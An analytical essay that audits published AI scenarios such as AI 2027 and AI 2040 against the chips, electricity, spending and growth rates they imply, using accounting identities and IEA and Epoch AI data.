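# Checking AI scenarios against the power, chips, money, labour and growth they require

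## AI stories and the quantities they imply

A scenario narrative describes how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop as a sequence of dated events. For example, a company might automate its own research one year, and a government might react the next. Several groups have published long narratives since 2024, and much of the debate about them concerns the events. But the events also require chips, electricity, buildings and money, and, in later chapters, robots and factories. An implied quantity is a physical or economic amount that must exist for a narrative to be true, whether or not the narrative states it. Auditing a narrative means deriving its implied quantities and comparing them with what the world could supply by the stated date.

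AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario, predicts "the internal deployment of hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants by 2027" on its *Research* page, which introduces the supporting forecasts. Internal deployment means that the company that builds the AI also uses it, here to do more AI research.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, worked out the hardware behind that prediction. Dean has the leading company running 600,000 copies of its model in the last quarter of 2027, each producing 430 tokens a second. (The summary gives a million copies by the end of the year.) A token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word. For every token, a chip must read the model and the stored context from memory, so memory speed limits how many copies it can serve. Dean therefore assumes a purpose-built chip with very fast memory, of which the company would need 10,000. Together they would have the processing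 power of a million H100s, the Nvidia chip that AI companies mostly bought in 2023 and 2024. At Dean's price of $600,000 each, including servers, they would cost $6 billion. At Dean's 2027 average of 550 watts per H100 equivalent, they would draw 0.55 gigawatts, roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Dean gives the assistants only 6% of the company's computing, because they also need computing to run experiments. Experiments take 35%, and training, synthetic data and paying customers take most of the rest. A story with those assistants in it therefore implies a company with chips equivalent to 15 million H100s, a computing bill of about $100 billion for the year and some 10 gigawatts of data centres that somebody has to build and connect. This is less far-fetched than it sounds, since OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and forecasts internally that it will have "low double-digit"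 gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026).

### What an audit can find

The basic measure is the requirement ratio, which is the amount a narrative requires by a given date divided by the most that suppliers could provide by then. A ratio above 1 suggests that the narrative requires more than could be supplied, though both numbers are subject to error.

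Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), the quantitative part of a scenario about Europe's position in an AI economy, checks its projection against the number of advanced chips that could be made. It projects that the world's AI data centres will reach 373 gigawatts in 2031. The machines that print advanced chips could in theory produce enough from 2026 onwards for 780 to 870 gigawatts, or 390 to 430 if half their capacity went to AI. The projected 373 gigawatts is 87 to 96 percent of that lower range, so the forecast passes the check.

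However, the division compares a stock, the 373 gigawatts existing at one moment, with a flow, the machines' output added up over several years. About 30 gigawatts already existed at the start of 2026, so the machines have to supply only 343, plus replacements for whatever wears out. Leaving replacements aside, the ratio falls to between 0.80 and 0.88. But AI's one-half share of the capacity is an assumption. If AI got 40%, the ratio would be between 0.99 and 1.10, and the forecast might fail.

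A narrative is beyond capacity when it requires more than identified suppliers could deliver in time. It contains an internal contradiction when its own figures cannot all be true, which an auditor can check without outside data. For example, the main table lists Dean's purpose-built chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory, but a note lists 360 memory stacks of 24 gigabytes each, which makes 8.6 terabytes. The memory left over after loading the model determines how many copies fit. Dean calculates a maximum of 440 copies per chip, but the same calculation with the smaller memory gives about 74. The most likely explanation is an error in the note, since stacks of 48 gigabytes would bring the total within 3% of the table's figure. Many contradictions will probably turn out to be errors of this kind, so an auditor should look for one before claiming to have refuted the narrative.

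A narrative can also be beyond precedent, meaning it requires a higher growth rate than any on record. In AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario of July 2026, real GDP grows by about 50% in 2032. No large economy has grown at anything like that rate. Hamamoto (2026) points out in *What Is AI 2040?* that a footnote in the scenario puts usual US growth at around 3%. The lack of precedent is a reason for doubt, but to prove the scenario impossible, a critic has to name the input that would run out.

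### Units

Gigawatts measure power, the rate at which something draws electricity, while terawatt-hours measure the energy it uses over time. One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. Dean's worldwide figure for AI at the end of 2027, about 62 gigawatts, would therefore come to about 540 terawatt-hours a year if every data centre ran at full power all year, and to less in practice. Builders and grid planners mostly use gigawatts, because the grid connection has to carry peak demand. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) defines a data centre's power capacity as the electrical supply it can deliver, which limits how much computing can run there.

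Power estimates also depend on whether they count only the chip or the whole facility, because a chip's rated power leaves out the rest of the server, the networking and the cooling. The newsletter Strange Loop Canon gives 700 watts for the leading AI chips of 2023 and an expected 1,200 for the next generation. Dean counts the whole facility and gets 1,000 watts for an H100 and 1,700 for its successor, the B200. Both facility figures are about 1.4 times the chip's rating. A million H100s therefore need a gigawatt, but multiplying by the chip's rating alone gives only 0.7.

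Chips differ too much in performance for a simple count to be useful, so forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing performance. The conversion works well for training but is rougher for running finished models, which depends more on memory speed, so Dean uses a separate unit based on memory speed for that. The number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt rises as newer hardware does more with each watt. In Dean's figures, a gigawatt held about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and would hold about 1.8 million if all the hardware dated from 2027. Comparisons between countries also depend on the unit. According to Europe 2031, China has about 11.5% of the world's AI computing in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work.

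### The supply chain

Chipmakers use EUV lithography machines to print the circuits of the most advanced chips onto wafers, 12-inch discs of silicon, with extreme-ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. TSMC of Taiwan processes most of the wafers for AI chips, and Dean estimates that one of its wafers yields about 28 working chips the size of an H100.

The memory comes from other factories. SK Hynix of South Korea is the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, ahead of Samsung and the US company Micron. This memory consists of chips stacked eight, twelve or sixteen high, and it supplies data to the processor fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory so closely that they work as one unit. Manufacturers build these units into servers, and operators install the servers in a data centre with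 its own cooling and power distribution. The data centre draws its electricity from the grid or from generators on site.

The binding constraint is the input that runs out first. It limits how fast everything else can grow, and it can change over time. In 2023 AI chips took about 3% of the output of TSMC's two most advanced production lines, so Dean expected no shortage of wafers before 2028. Dean expected packaging and memory to limit growth in chip production to about 1.65 times a year through 2027, and wafers to limit it to about 1.25 times a year after that. In Europe 2031, growth also slows to 1.25 times a year by 2031, mainly because there are too few EUV machines.

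### Five narratives

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It projects that the largest training cluster (one installation, not the world's total) will grow in powers of ten, reaching about 100 gigawatts in 2030, with 100 million H100-equivalents, a cost above $1 trillion and more than a fifth of US electricity production. These figures implicitly assume no gain in energy efficiency, since they work out to 1,000 watts per H100-equivalent, the same as in 2024. Aschenbrenner also expects an industrial explosion, but mostly doesn't quantify the robots and factories behind it.

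The nonprofit AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. Millions of people, including US Vice President Vance, read it, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, from 80,000 Hours. In the story, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Dean's supplement gives it the most complete estimates of required resources among the five stories. Its year-by-year table ends in December 2027 with 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide and $1 trillion a year of spending on AI data centres. By comparison, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment put the biggest US technology companies' spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion in 2026. Dean rates the forecasts of chip production as informed and the split of computing inside the leading company as a best guess. The figures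 leave out construction workers, grid equipment and the robot economy of the story's later years.

*The industrial explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes stages, whereas the other narratives give dates. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the whole stock of robots and factories could copy itself about once a year. The last stage brings very small machines. The headline numbers are rates, so calculating how many robots there would be also requires a starting stock and a starting date. Ten yearly doublings would turn ten thousand robots into about ten million, or ten million into about ten billion. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses standard data on US industry to reach a similar rate, with a fully automated economy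 that could double its output roughly every year.

Europe 2031, published in 2026, mainly forecasts data-centre capacity by region, in gigawatts. Europe grows from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, which leaves it with slightly more than 5% of the world total, while the United States holds a bit less than 70%. The forecast doesn't specify the power stations needed to supply these data centres. Seventy per cent of the 373-gigawatt world total is about 260 gigawatts, or nearly a fifth of the US generating capacity that Dean projects for 2027.

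The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026, and its announcement calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Its quantities still need checking, because a plan that requires impossible amounts cannot work. Data centres under construction in 2028 cost twice the US military budget, and the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034. Hamamoto reports that the treaty's inspectors account for every company holding more than 0.001% of world computing, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. That implies a world total of about 280 million around 2029, so the stock grows more than 200-fold in about five years.

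The 60 billion H100-equivalents would also need power. If energy efficiency improves by 26% a year after 2027, the historical trend that Dean uses, each would need about 110 watts in 2034. Together they would need about 6,500 gigawatts, nearly five times US generating capacity. AI-designed chips might be much more efficient than the trend predicts, but then the narrative depends on how much more efficient they are. Robots are harder to check. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* praises the plan but asks for more detail on its robotics forecasts.

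Figures in AI 2040 also differ between versions, so an audit needs to state which one it used. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to AI 2040's text, the yearly payment to each American adult starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. In the version Hamamoto read in October, it starts at $45,000 in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035.

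### Why readers miss the amounts

People follow a story by asking whether each event could lead to the next, such as whether China would accept an offer or whether a company with a large lead would pause. A chapter can pass that test with almost any quantities in it. Astral Codex Ten describes AI 2040's middle years as the work of "millions to billions" of genius-level AIs. That range implies a thousandfold difference in hardware, which a reader following the plot could easily miss.

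A footnote in AI 2040 had world GDP growing "roughly 200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s, which literally means multiplying it by a one followed by 200 zeros. The writers evidently meant 200-fold, the figure they give for average wealth in the same footnote. A reader pointed out the error in the comments on the AI Futures Project announcement. The error doesn't affect the plan, but it was published in a document that had taken up most of its writers' time for a year.

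The AI Futures Project argues that the story form is itself a test, because most policy proposals turn out to be unworkable when somebody tries to write a detailed and plausible account of their success. Séb Krier, an AI policy commentator, objects that the form locks in assumptions and makes a story look more coherent than it is. Hamamoto reports both positions. The AI Futures Project seems right about events, since a writer who has to describe each step will notice a missing one. But writing the story does not reveal a shortage of power stations unless somebody also calculates how much power the story requires.

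The AI Futures Project did many of those calculations but put them in supplements, which readers of the story may never see. In a Hacker News thread that began with a comment by mchusma, one reader complained, without giving figures, that AI 2027 ignored all the physical limits on making chips. Another replied with a link to Dean's forecast.

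## Turning a story into a set of accounts

Dean's supplement to AI 2027 includes a yearly table of chips, power and money, so a reader can check whether its figures fit together. The check uses accounting identities, which are equations that are true by definition. A company that starts the year with 40 machines, buys 60 and scraps none ends it with 100. An audit of an AI scenario mainly needs four identities:

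- Next year's stock of chips equals this year's stock plus production minus retirements: S(t+1) = S(t) + P(t) − R(t).
- Power equals the number of chips in each generation g times the watts each one needs, including cooling, added up over all generations: W = Σ N(g) × w(g).
- Spending equals the number of units bought times the cost of each: C = P × c.
- The number of AI copies equals the hardware available divided by the hardware that one copy needs at a given speed v: A = H ÷ h(v).

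The first identity is exact if everyone counts the same thing. The others depend on conversion factors, such as watts per chip, and any error in those factors carries directly into the result.

### Where the method comes from

In *Industrial Dynamics* (1961), Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, built a general modelling method on the first identity. He described a factory as a set of stocks, such as inventory and workers, that change only through flows, such as deliveries and hiring. In 1972 another MIT team applied the method to world population, industry and resources in *The Limits to Growth*. Critics mostly attacked the book's assumptions about resources and technology, because its bookkeeping was sound.

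Economists developed a similar method for money. In 1952 Morris Copeland published accounts of the US economy that recorded each payment twice, once for the sector that paid and once for the sector that received it. Wynne Godley and Marc Lavoie built models on this principle in *Monetary Economics* (2007), a standard text of stock-flow consistent economics. In these models all money comes from somewhere and goes somewhere, and any surplus or deficit changes somebody's savings or debts.

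Dean's figures for 2024 can be checked using the same principle. They imply $200 billion of AI hardware purchases, and Dean attributes roughly 60% of the hardware to Nvidia, so Nvidia should have received about $120 billion. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year to January 2025 as $115 billion.

### The AI 2027 table

All the figures in Dean's table are global. Its columns for 2025 to 2027 were forecasts when the table came out in April 2025.

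| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made, in H100-sized units (millions) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Performance for a given chip area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Production (million H100-equivalents) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at year end (million H100-equivalents) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
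| Spending on AI data centres ($ billion) | 110 | 270 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Watts per H100-equivalent | 1,300 | 1,000 | 750 | 700 | 550 |
| Total power (gigawatts) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

The third row is the product of the first two. For 2027 it is 25 million times 2.4, or 60 million H100-equivalents. The past trend in chip performance would give 2.2, but Dean raised it to 2.4 because AI helps to design chips in the story. At 2.2, production would be 55 million, so 5 million of the H100-equivalents depend on AI already helping to design chips as the story describes.

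The next table compares the stated totals with what the simplest version of each identity gives.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous stock plus production (millions) | 9 | 19.5 | 43 | 100 |
| Stated stock | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Stock times that year's watts (gigawatts) | 8.5 | 13.5 | 28 | 55 |
| Stated power | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |
| Production times unit cost ($ billion) | 200 | 275 | 500 | 900 |
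| Stated spending | 270 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

### Chips that wear out

The 60 million H100-equivalents produced in 2027 and the previous 40 million add up to the stated 100 million only if none retire that year. But a note to the table gives chips an assumed usable life of roughly four years, so the 2 million from 2023 should retire during 2027.

The table includes retirements through 2026 but none after that. In 2026 the stock should have risen to 43 million, but the table has 40 million, so 3 million must have gone out of use. Another 2 million went out of use in the previous two years, making 5 million by the end of 2026. Only 4 million H100-equivalents existed at the end of 2023, so some of the retired chips were less than three years old.

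This is untidy, but it barely affects the total. Production from 2024 to 2027 adds up to 101 million chips, so a strict four-year life also gives about 100 million. Production grows so fast that the chips made four years earlier equal only 3% of the new ones. Epoch AI got a similar result when it estimated the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips up to 2024. Its estimate grew 2.3 times a year with an assumed average life of five years, and the growth rate was the same with three or nine.

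Chip retirements will matter more when growth slows. If chip production grew by Dean's 25% a year after 2027, factories would make about 61 million H100-sized chips in 2031, and the 25 million made in 2027 would reach the end of their four-year life. About 40% of production would replace old chips. A story set in the 2030s therefore needs to state how long chips last, but the evidence on this is weak. The two studies behind Epoch AI's range found that a chip failed on average once every 2.9 years in an older supercomputer and about once every nine years in Meta's training of Llama 3.1. Many of those failures were probably repairable, and owners may scrap working chips because newer ones are cheaper to run.

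For now, how the stock is defined matters more than retirements. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Dean's figure of 18 million for that date fits neither definition, because it is below the number sold and above both estimates of the number running.

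### Power by year of manufacture

An old chip keeps drawing as much power as it did when new. Dean's figure of 550 watts per H100-equivalent applies only to units made in 2027, and multiplying the whole stock by it gives 55 gigawatts. Dean's stated total of 62 gigawatts is the sum of 33 gigawatts for the 60 million new units and 29 gigawatts for the 40 million older ones. The shorter method is 7 gigawatts too low because it treats the older units as if they were as efficient as the new ones. An auditor therefore has to record how many chips were made in each year, and subtract retired chips from the year they were made. Doing this for production from 2024 to 2027 gives 64 gigawatts, and the 2-gigawatt difference from Dean's total is small enough to ignore.

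The mix of chip generations matters as much when converting power into chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 needs 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. The newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, or 826 watts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 could therefore power 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s, or 2.3 million if they were all GB200s. Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales in each period to estimate the mix and got 1.7 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gave 1.6 million.

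These wattages are also a problem for Dean's table. Dean allows 1,000 watts for an H100 including cooling, while Epoch AI's figure of 1,453 watts excludes cooling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the power of a whole site at roughly twice the rated power of its chips, whereas Dean's ratio is about 1.4. With Epoch AI's ratio, the same 100 million H100-equivalents would need almost 90 gigawatts. This discrepancy is much larger than the one caused by mixing up generations, and checking the table for internal consistency would not reveal it.

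### The cost of the buildings

Multiplying units by unit cost gives $900 billion for 2027, but the table lists $1 trillion. Rounding could explain some of the difference, but the unit cost also apparently covers only servers and networking, while the total includes the buildings, cooling and power supply. That leaves about $100 billion for the buildings and their equipment.

The new hardware in 2027 needs 33 gigawatts, so $100 billion for buildings would work out to $3 billion per gigawatt, down from about $15 billion in 2025 and $6 billion in 2026. The table doesn't explain such a steep fall, and rounding is too small to account for most of it. If buildings cost as much per gigawatt in 2027 as in 2025, they would come to $500 billion and the total to $1.4 trillion. The 2027 gap may therefore be the largest problem in the table, even though it looks the most like rounding.

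Dean's figures for the leading company are also inconsistent. The company's quarterly computing costs for 2027 add up to $120 billion, but the annual table lists $100 billion. The difference is too large to be due to rounding, though the story would hardly change if the higher figure were right.

Multiplying units by price is only moderately accurate, even for past sales. Epoch AI did the reverse, dividing Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices, and got 4.3 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 2.5 million of the later Blackwell chips up to October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had disclosed 4 million and 3 million. A discrepancy of 10 or 15% is therefore weak evidence against a forecast.

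### From the world to one company

An auditor also has to keep track of whose hardware a figure describes. In a newsletter post about AI 2027, Friedman assigned the story's leading company 100 million H100-equivalents, which is Dean's figure for the whole world, and calculated that they would draw 70 gigawatts. A commenter pointed to the row for late 2027, in which the world has 80 million and the company uses 18% of them, or about 14 million. At Friedman's 700 watts each, those would draw 10 gigawatts, in line with Dean's estimate.

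### The hardware behind the AI workforce

The figure of 10,000 purpose-built chips for the assistants comes from taking 6% of the company's 15 million H100-equivalents and rounding up to a million. Working out how many copies those chips can run is harder.

For each token, a chip reads the model once for all the copies it is serving and reads each copy's stored context separately. Each copy therefore produces v = M ÷ (m + b × k) tokens a second, where M is the memory speed, m the size of the model, b the number of copies and k the size of one context. Dean's chip reads 720 terabytes a second. A model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each, and a context of 20,000 tokens takes up 25 gigabytes. With 440 copies on a chip, each copy produces 45 tokens a second.

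Spreading the model over ten chips and serving only ten copies raises each copy's speed to about 1,350 tokens a second. A thousand chips can therefore run 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 fast ones, and the fast ones produce about a fifteenth as much text in total. So the number of copies is little guide to the hardware needed unless their speed is also given. Adding chips can speed up a copy only so far, because the chips have to exchange results. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates maximum speeds for several well-known models on H100s, and notes that real systems will be slower.

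Dean chose combinations between these extremes. The last row of this table is not in Dean's forecast. It compares the arithmetic that the assistants need with the most their chips could do using 8-bit numbers. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, the rule used in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*

| 2027 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
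| Company's hardware (million H100-equivalents) | 7 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Hardware for the assistants (millions, rounded by Dean) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Copies | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens a second per copy | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
| Model size (trillion parameters) | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Arithmetic needed, as a share of the 8-bit maximum | 174% | 195% | 114% | 52% |

The memory formula reproduces the first column exactly if each instance of the model spans four chips and serves 300 copies. The last column is also consistent with the formula, because at 60 copies per chip the contexts and the model take up less than 3 terabytes, which fits even the smaller of the two memory sizes given for Dean's chip.

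Dean's calculation considers only memory, whereas Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the time needed for arithmetic and for moving data, and uses whichever is longer. By that method, the assistants of the first three quarters need more arithmetic than their chips can do in 8-bit. Dean's table specifies 8-bit numbers, but the accompanying calculation uses 4-bit ones, which chips can typically process twice as fast. In 4-bit, the first two quarters would still need 87% and 98% of the maximum. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs on Nvidia chips and found that the runs achieved about 65% of the maximum.

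Taken literally, then, the figures for early 2027 contradict each other. A sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, might resolve this. Dean counts a model with 20 trillion parameters, of which 2.5 trillion are active, as equivalent to an ordinary model with 10 trillion. Such a model would need only 25% of the arithmetic, and the first two quarters would fit even at 8-bit precision. But its parameters would take up twice as much memory, so the memory calculation would need redoing.

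The AI workforce of late 2027 fits alongside the company's other uses of its hardware because the model has shrunk to a fifth of its original size. Running at 65% of the 8-bit maximum, 600,000 copies of the 2-trillion-parameter model need about 0.8 million H100-equivalents, or 6% of the company's hardware. With 10 trillion parameters, they would need 4 million, or 27%. The company would have to take the difference from experiments, training or customers. Dean attributes the smaller size to a surge in algorithmic efficiency, which the identities can neither support nor rule out.

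Longer contexts also reduce the number of tokens a chip can produce. Dean assumes 20,000 tokens of context, which was typical of OpenAI's paying developers, but an AI doing research might need far more. With 128,000 tokens, 60 copies per chip could reach at most 75 tokens a second each, if the smaller model stored as much data per token as the large one. Epoch AI estimates that, for a real model, lengthening each request from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts the output of the world's Blackwell chips from 20 billion tokens a second to 500 million.

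Two other omissions roughly cancel out. Dean assumes that chips use their full memory speed, while Epoch AI's test runs achieved about 30% of that speed. But Dean leaves out speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Epoch AI estimates that this can triple a model's writing speed.

Finally, copies have to be converted into workers, and the result depends on the method. Dean's 600,000 copies would write about 22 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 was already producing about 19 trillion a day in 2025, so this volume of text is not new, though GPT-5 was a much smaller model. Epoch AI also estimated, from the speed of human thought, that a person produces 240,000 tokens per working day. At that rate, 22 trillion tokens would equal the output of about 93 million people. A conversion based on the number of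 tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that the evaluator METR had timed with humans gives between 3 million and 28 million people. The story's claim is about the quality of the tokens, which can't be tested by counting chips.

### What the identities leave open

Arithmetic can expose contradictions, but it cannot show that anyone can supply the amounts. Suppose every quantity in Dean's table were ten times as large, with the same cost and watts per unit. Production of 600 million H100-equivalents would bring the stock to a billion, and they would draw 620 gigawatts, nearly half of the US generating capacity that Dean projects for 2027. That year's hardware would cost $9 trillion. The identities would hold just as well, and only evidence about power stations, chip factories and buyers could show that the larger table was impossible.

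## Electricity: what grid and satellite records allow

To judge whether power stations could supply the AI in a scenario, it helps to know how much electricity AI already uses. There are no official statistics on this, and data-centre owners rarely publish their meter readings, so analysts estimate it from chip sales, satellite images and applications to utilities and grid operators.

For each type of AI chip, Epoch AI multiplies the five largest manufacturers' unit sales by the chip's rated power, roughly the most it can draw for long periods, and then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and power distribution. By this method, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand. This figure is nearer to a maximum than to actual use, because it assumes that owners have installed every chip and run them all at full power at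 once.

Satellite images show construction, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, tracks 93 large AI-only sites with them. *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that the IEA found capacity had grown tenfold in two years, though probably from a low starting point. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so an analyst can estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment outside, but the images don't show how many racks inside are full.

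Site estimates can also fill gaps in the sales data. Direct evidence on sales of Amazon's Trainium chips is weak, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* starts from two data centres that Amazon and Anthropic built, which had an estimated 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. Epoch AI suggests these are about half of all the Trainium2 chips in use, which would put the total at about 2.6 million.

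Applications to utilities and grid operators tend to overstate future demand. Developers often ask for a larger connection than they need at first and fill the building with servers gradually, as the IEA explains in an April 2026 report. They will also abandon some projects.

### Three figures for the same chips

Published power figures for the end of 2025 seem to differ by a factor of three. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gave an estimate of over 10 gigawatts. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 has 15 gigawatts, and Europe 2031 starts from about 30.

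The estimates differ mainly in how much of the data centre they include. Business Today (2026), reporting on a Stanford study, gives a total of 29.6 gigawatts, of which the chips account for 11.8. The article describes the total as power that data centres were using, but it matches Epoch AI's estimate of what they would need at full power. Dean's figure for watts per chip is about 1.4 times the chip's rating, so dividing Dean's total by 1.4 gives the power for the chips alone.

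| | Published figure (gigawatts) | Multiple of the chips' rated power | Chips alone (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | over 10 | 1 | over 10 |
| Dean, forecast for the end of 2025 | 15 | about 1.4 | about 10.5 |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | 29.6 | 2.5 | 11.8 |

The three sources' figures for the chips therefore agree to within a fifth. Some of the remaining difference is probably due to timing, since the January estimate covered just over 15 million H100-equivalents and Epoch AI's later total for the end of 2025 is about 20 million.

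Sources disagree on the multiple that converts chip power to power for the whole facility. For 11.8 gigawatts of chips, Dean's multiple gives 17 gigawatts, the multiple of roughly 2 in Epoch AI's sales database would give 24, and a multiple of 2.5 gives 30. An auditor must multiply Dean's facility figures by about 1.75 to compare them with the 30-gigawatt figure.

This conversion means that AI 2027 requires faster growth in data-centre capacity. The scenario implies about 50 gigawatts of AI data centres in the United States by the end of 2027, or about 88 in Epoch AI's terms. If the US share of world capacity was already about 70%, as Europe 2031 expects for 2031, the country had about 21 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and would have to double its capacity in each of the next two years. Europe 2031 says world capacity is growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year, so AI 2027 needs roughly that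 pace to continue. Without the conversion, a factor of about 1.5 a year would seem to be enough.

At 70% of full power, 50 gigawatts would use about 7% of US electricity, and 88 gigawatts would use about 13%. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that all US data centres could use up to 12% by 2028. AI 2027's electricity use is therefore within that projection on Dean's definition and slightly above it on Epoch AI's. The projection also covers data centres that do other work, which the AI 2027 figures leave out.

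### 300 gigawatts against 1,000 terawatt-hours

Europe 2031 reaches 373 gigawatts in 2031 after growing 25% in the last year, which implies about 300 gigawatts in 2030. It draws on an earlier AI Futures Project forecast that had 435 gigawatts by 2030. At an average load of 70%, 300 gigawatts would use 300 × 8.76 × 0.7, or about 1,840 terawatt-hours a year. But Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 expects all the world's data centres to use only about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030.

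The gap is even larger than this, because about half of the IEA's total is for data centres that don't focus on AI. Enlit reports that in April the IEA projected a total of 950 terawatt-hours, including 465 for AI-focused data centres. If the other 485 stays the same, the November total leaves about 515 for AI, and Europe 2031 needs 3.6 times as much.

Some of the gap between 1,840 and 515 terawatt-hours comes from definitions. The 300 gigawatts is the capacity at the end of 2030, while the terawatt-hours accumulate over the year. If capacity grows 1.3 times during 2030, it averages about 263 gigawatts. Epoch AI notes that chips also take several months to go from sale to use, and a six-month delay lowers the average to about 231. Together, these corrections reduce the 1,840 terawatt-hours to about 1,400. Using a multiple of 2 instead of 2.5 to account for the rest of the facility reduces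 the total to about 1,130. To reach 515, the average load would have to fall from 70% to about 32%, which seems too low for such expensive equipment.

The same corrections also fail for 2025. They leave only about 11 gigawatts of average capacity, which could use at most 97 terawatt-hours that year. Yet the IEA's figures imply that AI-focused data centres used about 155 terawatt-hours. Either the corrections are too large, or the IEA's category includes equipment that Epoch AI doesn't count, such as ordinary servers in the same buildings. Either way, definitions can't be the main reason the IEA's figure for 2030 is so much lower.

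Europe 2031 and the IEA's projection differ mainly in their growth rates. In Europe 2031, capacity grows tenfold in five years, or about 58% a year. In the IEA's projection, AI-focused data centres triple their consumption, which is about 25% a year. These data centres' consumption grew by 50% in 2025. Five more years at that rate would bring it to about 1,180 terawatt-hours, more than twice the IEA's figure and about a third below Europe 2031's.

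The IEA has good reasons for expecting a slowdown. Its April report found that shortages of grid connections, electrical equipment and memory chips had made faster growth before 2030 less likely, although demand could exceed its projection after that. Its earlier forecast for 2025 also proved accurate, as total data-centre consumption rose 17%. However, Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) specifies that the 1,000 terawatt-hours come from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario. That scenario follows the policies governments have adopted or announced, and doesn't estimate the most the world could supply.

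Europe 2031 limits the world total only by chip production, so it effectively assumes that every chip will get electricity. Its supporters could reply that chip factories are already working close to capacity, and that companies will find power for hardware they have paid so much for. They could also cite the IEA's own satellite finding of tenfold growth. The ratio of 3.6 means that power has to arrive much faster than the IEA expects for the forecast to come true. That doesn't prove that the forecast is impossible, because the IEA's projection is not a maximum.

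### Energy and connections

Europe 2031 needs about 1,325 terawatt-hours more than the IEA projects for AI in 2030, and the world could probably generate it. In the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, world consumption rises from 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 30,700 in 2027, or by about 1,050 a year. Adding the scenario's extra demand over five years would raise the annual increase to about 1,300. According to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, renewable output will grow by about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. Other users would take most of that growth, so much of the extra power for AI would probably come from gas and coal.

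In AI 2040, the energy itself would run short. If chip efficiency keeps improving at its historical rate, the scenario's chips would need about 6,500 gigawatts in 2034. Running all year, they would use about 57,000 terawatt-hours, twice as much electricity as the world used in 2025.

For the next few years, the harder problem is getting power to particular sites at times of peak demand. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would need 50 gigawatts in total, about the peak demand of the United Kingdom, according to 金融界's report on the November outlook. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than all customers there now use at the peak. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in connection queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. That total includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries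 as well as data centres, so it measures grid congestion rather than demand for electricity.

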